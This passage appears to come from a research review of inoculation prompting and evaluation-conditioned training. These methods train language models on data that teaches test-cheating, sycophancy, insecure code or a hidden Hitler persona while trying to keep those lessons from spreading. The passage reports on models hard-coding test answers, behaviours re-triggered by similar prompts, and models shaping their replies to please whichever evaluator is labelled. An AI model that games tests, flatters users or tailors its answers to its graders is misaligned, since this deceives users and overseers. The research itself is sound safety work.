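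They also trained a model only on programs that passed the visible test by writing in the expected answer. When the training prompts asked for programs that would fail on any other input, the model later cheated less than one trained with ordinary prompts. With two of the four wordings they tried, it did better than it had before training. In the earlier experiment, where training on honest solutions increased cheating, the researchers had done nearly the opposite by deleting an instruction to cheat from the prompts.

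A small calculation suggests why the method works. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes 30% of the time, and the training examples would raise this to 90%. Its odds of agreeing would have to rise from 3/7 to 9, a factor of 21. If an added instruction already makes it agree 85% of the time, training has to raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.6. Even if that whole change carries over to prompts without the instruction, the model will then agree about 40% of the time rather than 90%.

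On this account, the instructions that most strongly produce the unwanted behaviour before training should work best. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, no instruction made the untrained model cheat, so there was nothing to compare. Wording can matter a great deal, since changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" removed much of the effect on sycophancy.

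### Inoculation as explaining away

If the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes it less likely that it rained. Statisticians call this explaining away. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who independently developed the same method and also called their paper *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the method works this way. The model treats unexplained insecure code as a sign of malice, and training on many such examples can make it malicious in general. If the prompt includes "You are a malicious, evil assistant", that instruction explains the insecure code, so training does less to change the model's usual character. In three sets of experiments, that one sentence greatly reduced the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated questions, while the model still learned the narrow task.

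The best evidence for this reading is that the prompt has to mean something relevant to the model. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt very similar to an effective one, but that didn't mention errors in the code, gave no protection. They also taught a model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned the associations. But meaning may not explain the whole effect. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, cite research that attributes part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt and then removing it.

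Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give explaining away a mathematical form. They use the same result as the study of sycophancy, that ideal training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(k × reward). If the reward is a sum of separate preferences, then

log(new probability) = log(old probability) + k × (score for accuracy + score for agreement + …) + constant.

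An inoculation prompt raises the old probability of agreeing replies, so the prompt supplies the agreement term rather than training. Developers can get the same result by subtracting the term from the reward, shifting the model's internal activity towards agreement during training, or removing the examples that reward agreement. Bhalla and colleagues planted five unwanted traits, such as overconfidence, in 5% of a model's training data. All four methods could reduce the traits, but removing data was less reliable for traits that spread through a whole reply.

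Inoculation is meant to keep a model from concluding that people want a behaviour everywhere because training happened to reward it. The experiments measured how often models behaved badly, not what they believed about their overseers, so they did not test entrenchment. However, according to Anthropic's summary of the work by Wichers and colleagues, training for more passes through the same data weakened the protection in some cases.

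### Leaks under similar prompts

The lesson that inoculation keeps out of ordinary conversations may remain in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Without a prompt, the model behaved well. When they told it "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

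In another experiment, the researchers hid 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography among 3,000 harmless examples. Models trained on this data without inoculation gave Hitler's name in 31% of replies when asked who they were in the format of the hidden examples. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, seven of the ten gave the name at most 1% of the time. Restoring the prompt brought the figure close to 100%, but some models also gave the name after the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters". These models seem to have tied the behaviour partly to the form of the prompt, because a model that had only learned to produce the behaviour on request should not produce it when told not to.

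The leak was smaller when a model learned from replies it had written itself, as in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact inoculation prompt, it then gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time if it had written those answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. When it had trained on its own answers, prompts with similar or opposite meanings had no visible effect. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. These results matter in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation in training some of its Claude models.

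*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives the behaviour more strongly when the model's internal activity is closer to its activity under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted leaks better than similarity between the prompts' texts, so it could help developers find dangerous prompts before release. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a further training stage that teaches the model to answer under the inoculation prompt as it does without it.

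Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with a new token that users can't type. After training on reckless advice about extreme sports, one model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when users typed the English prompt if it had been trained with an established form of inoculation, and 0.1% of the time if it had been trained with the new token. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. The method also failed on sycophancy, where the same model confirmed users' wrong answers 29.8% of the time with no inoculation, 27.4% with the new token and 17.7% with the English prompt.

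O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, first trained a model on documents explaining that a new token marks a setting where unsafe behaviour is allowed, then used the token as the inoculation prompt. The rate of risky advice fell from 49% to 21%, but related prompts brought some of the risky advice back, and ordinary inoculation worked better.

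### Telling a model who is grading it

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with the kind of evaluator that produced its feedback. When the model is used, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training. This comes closer to correcting the feedback model itself than inoculation does, because inoculation describes the behaviour in a training example rather than the evaluator.

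The researchers tested this on sycophancy with one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while confirming it earned s points, where s measured how suggestible the evaluator was and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If s averages 1, a model that doesn't know s earns as much on average by confirming wrong answers as by rejecting them. A model that sees s in a label has a reason to reject wrong answers whenever s is below 1. The researchers then tested the model with a label of zero, a value it had never seen.

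| Training | Confirmed a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Random labels made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the labels' content and not from the extra text. But the method was unreliable. Of nine training runs with correct labels, six worked well and three left the model as sycophantic as before.

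In a second experiment, a model learned from political articles written from four points of view, two progressive and two conservative. When each training article was labelled with its viewpoint and the trained model was given the label "UNBIASED" in use, 64.8% of its pairs of replies were even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before training on the articles, so the labels reversed less than half of the drop. The program that graded the replies was closely related to the one that wrote the training articles, and may have favoured its style.

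Harris and colleagues present these tests as a small proof of concept and did not compare the method with inoculation. The method addresses cases where a learner doesn't know how its feedback was produced, much as the manager's assistant didn't know its own error rate. Developers have to know an evaluator's faults before they can describe them, and in these tests the researchers chose the faults themselves. They did not measure what the models believed about their evaluators, or start with a model that was already confident in a false belief, so it is unknown whether labels can undo entrenchment.

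The method may also encourage behavior very close to the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured. When the researchers varied the label, the model trained on sums confirmed more wrong answers as the label described a more suggestible evaluator. It had learned to give each evaluator what that evaluator rewards. Anyone who could change the label, or persuade the model that its evaluator was easily pleased, might bring the sycophancy back.
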